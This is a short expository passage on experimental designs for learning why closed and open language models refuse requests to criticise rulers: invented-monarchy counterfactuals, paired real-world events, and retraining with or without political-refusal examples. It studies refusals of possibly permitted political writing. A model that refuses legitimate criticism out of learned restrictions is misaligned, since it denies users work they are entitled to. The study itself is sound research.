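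Researchers without access to a closed model's training can still investigate why it refuses by varying the request. They could describe an invented monarchy in two versions that differ only in whether insulting the king is a crime, then ask for a flyer criticizing him. If the model refused more often when it was a crime, that would show that it responds to the law itself, since it can't have learned anything about an invented king. Researchers could also change whether the user lives in that country, to test whether the model is reacting to the danger to the user. Asking for a flyer that praises the king would show whether the model avoids criticism or political flyers in general.

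Frank uses a related method with real events, pairing the Tiananmen Square killings with the shootings at Kent State University in Ohio, and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang with the American internment of people of Japanese descent. Such pairs don't control for how much training data the model had about each event. For an open base model, researchers could control for this by repeating the post-training with and without examples of political refusals. If only the version trained on those examples refused to criticise particular rulers, then whatever explanation the model produced, the examples would be the cause of the refusals.
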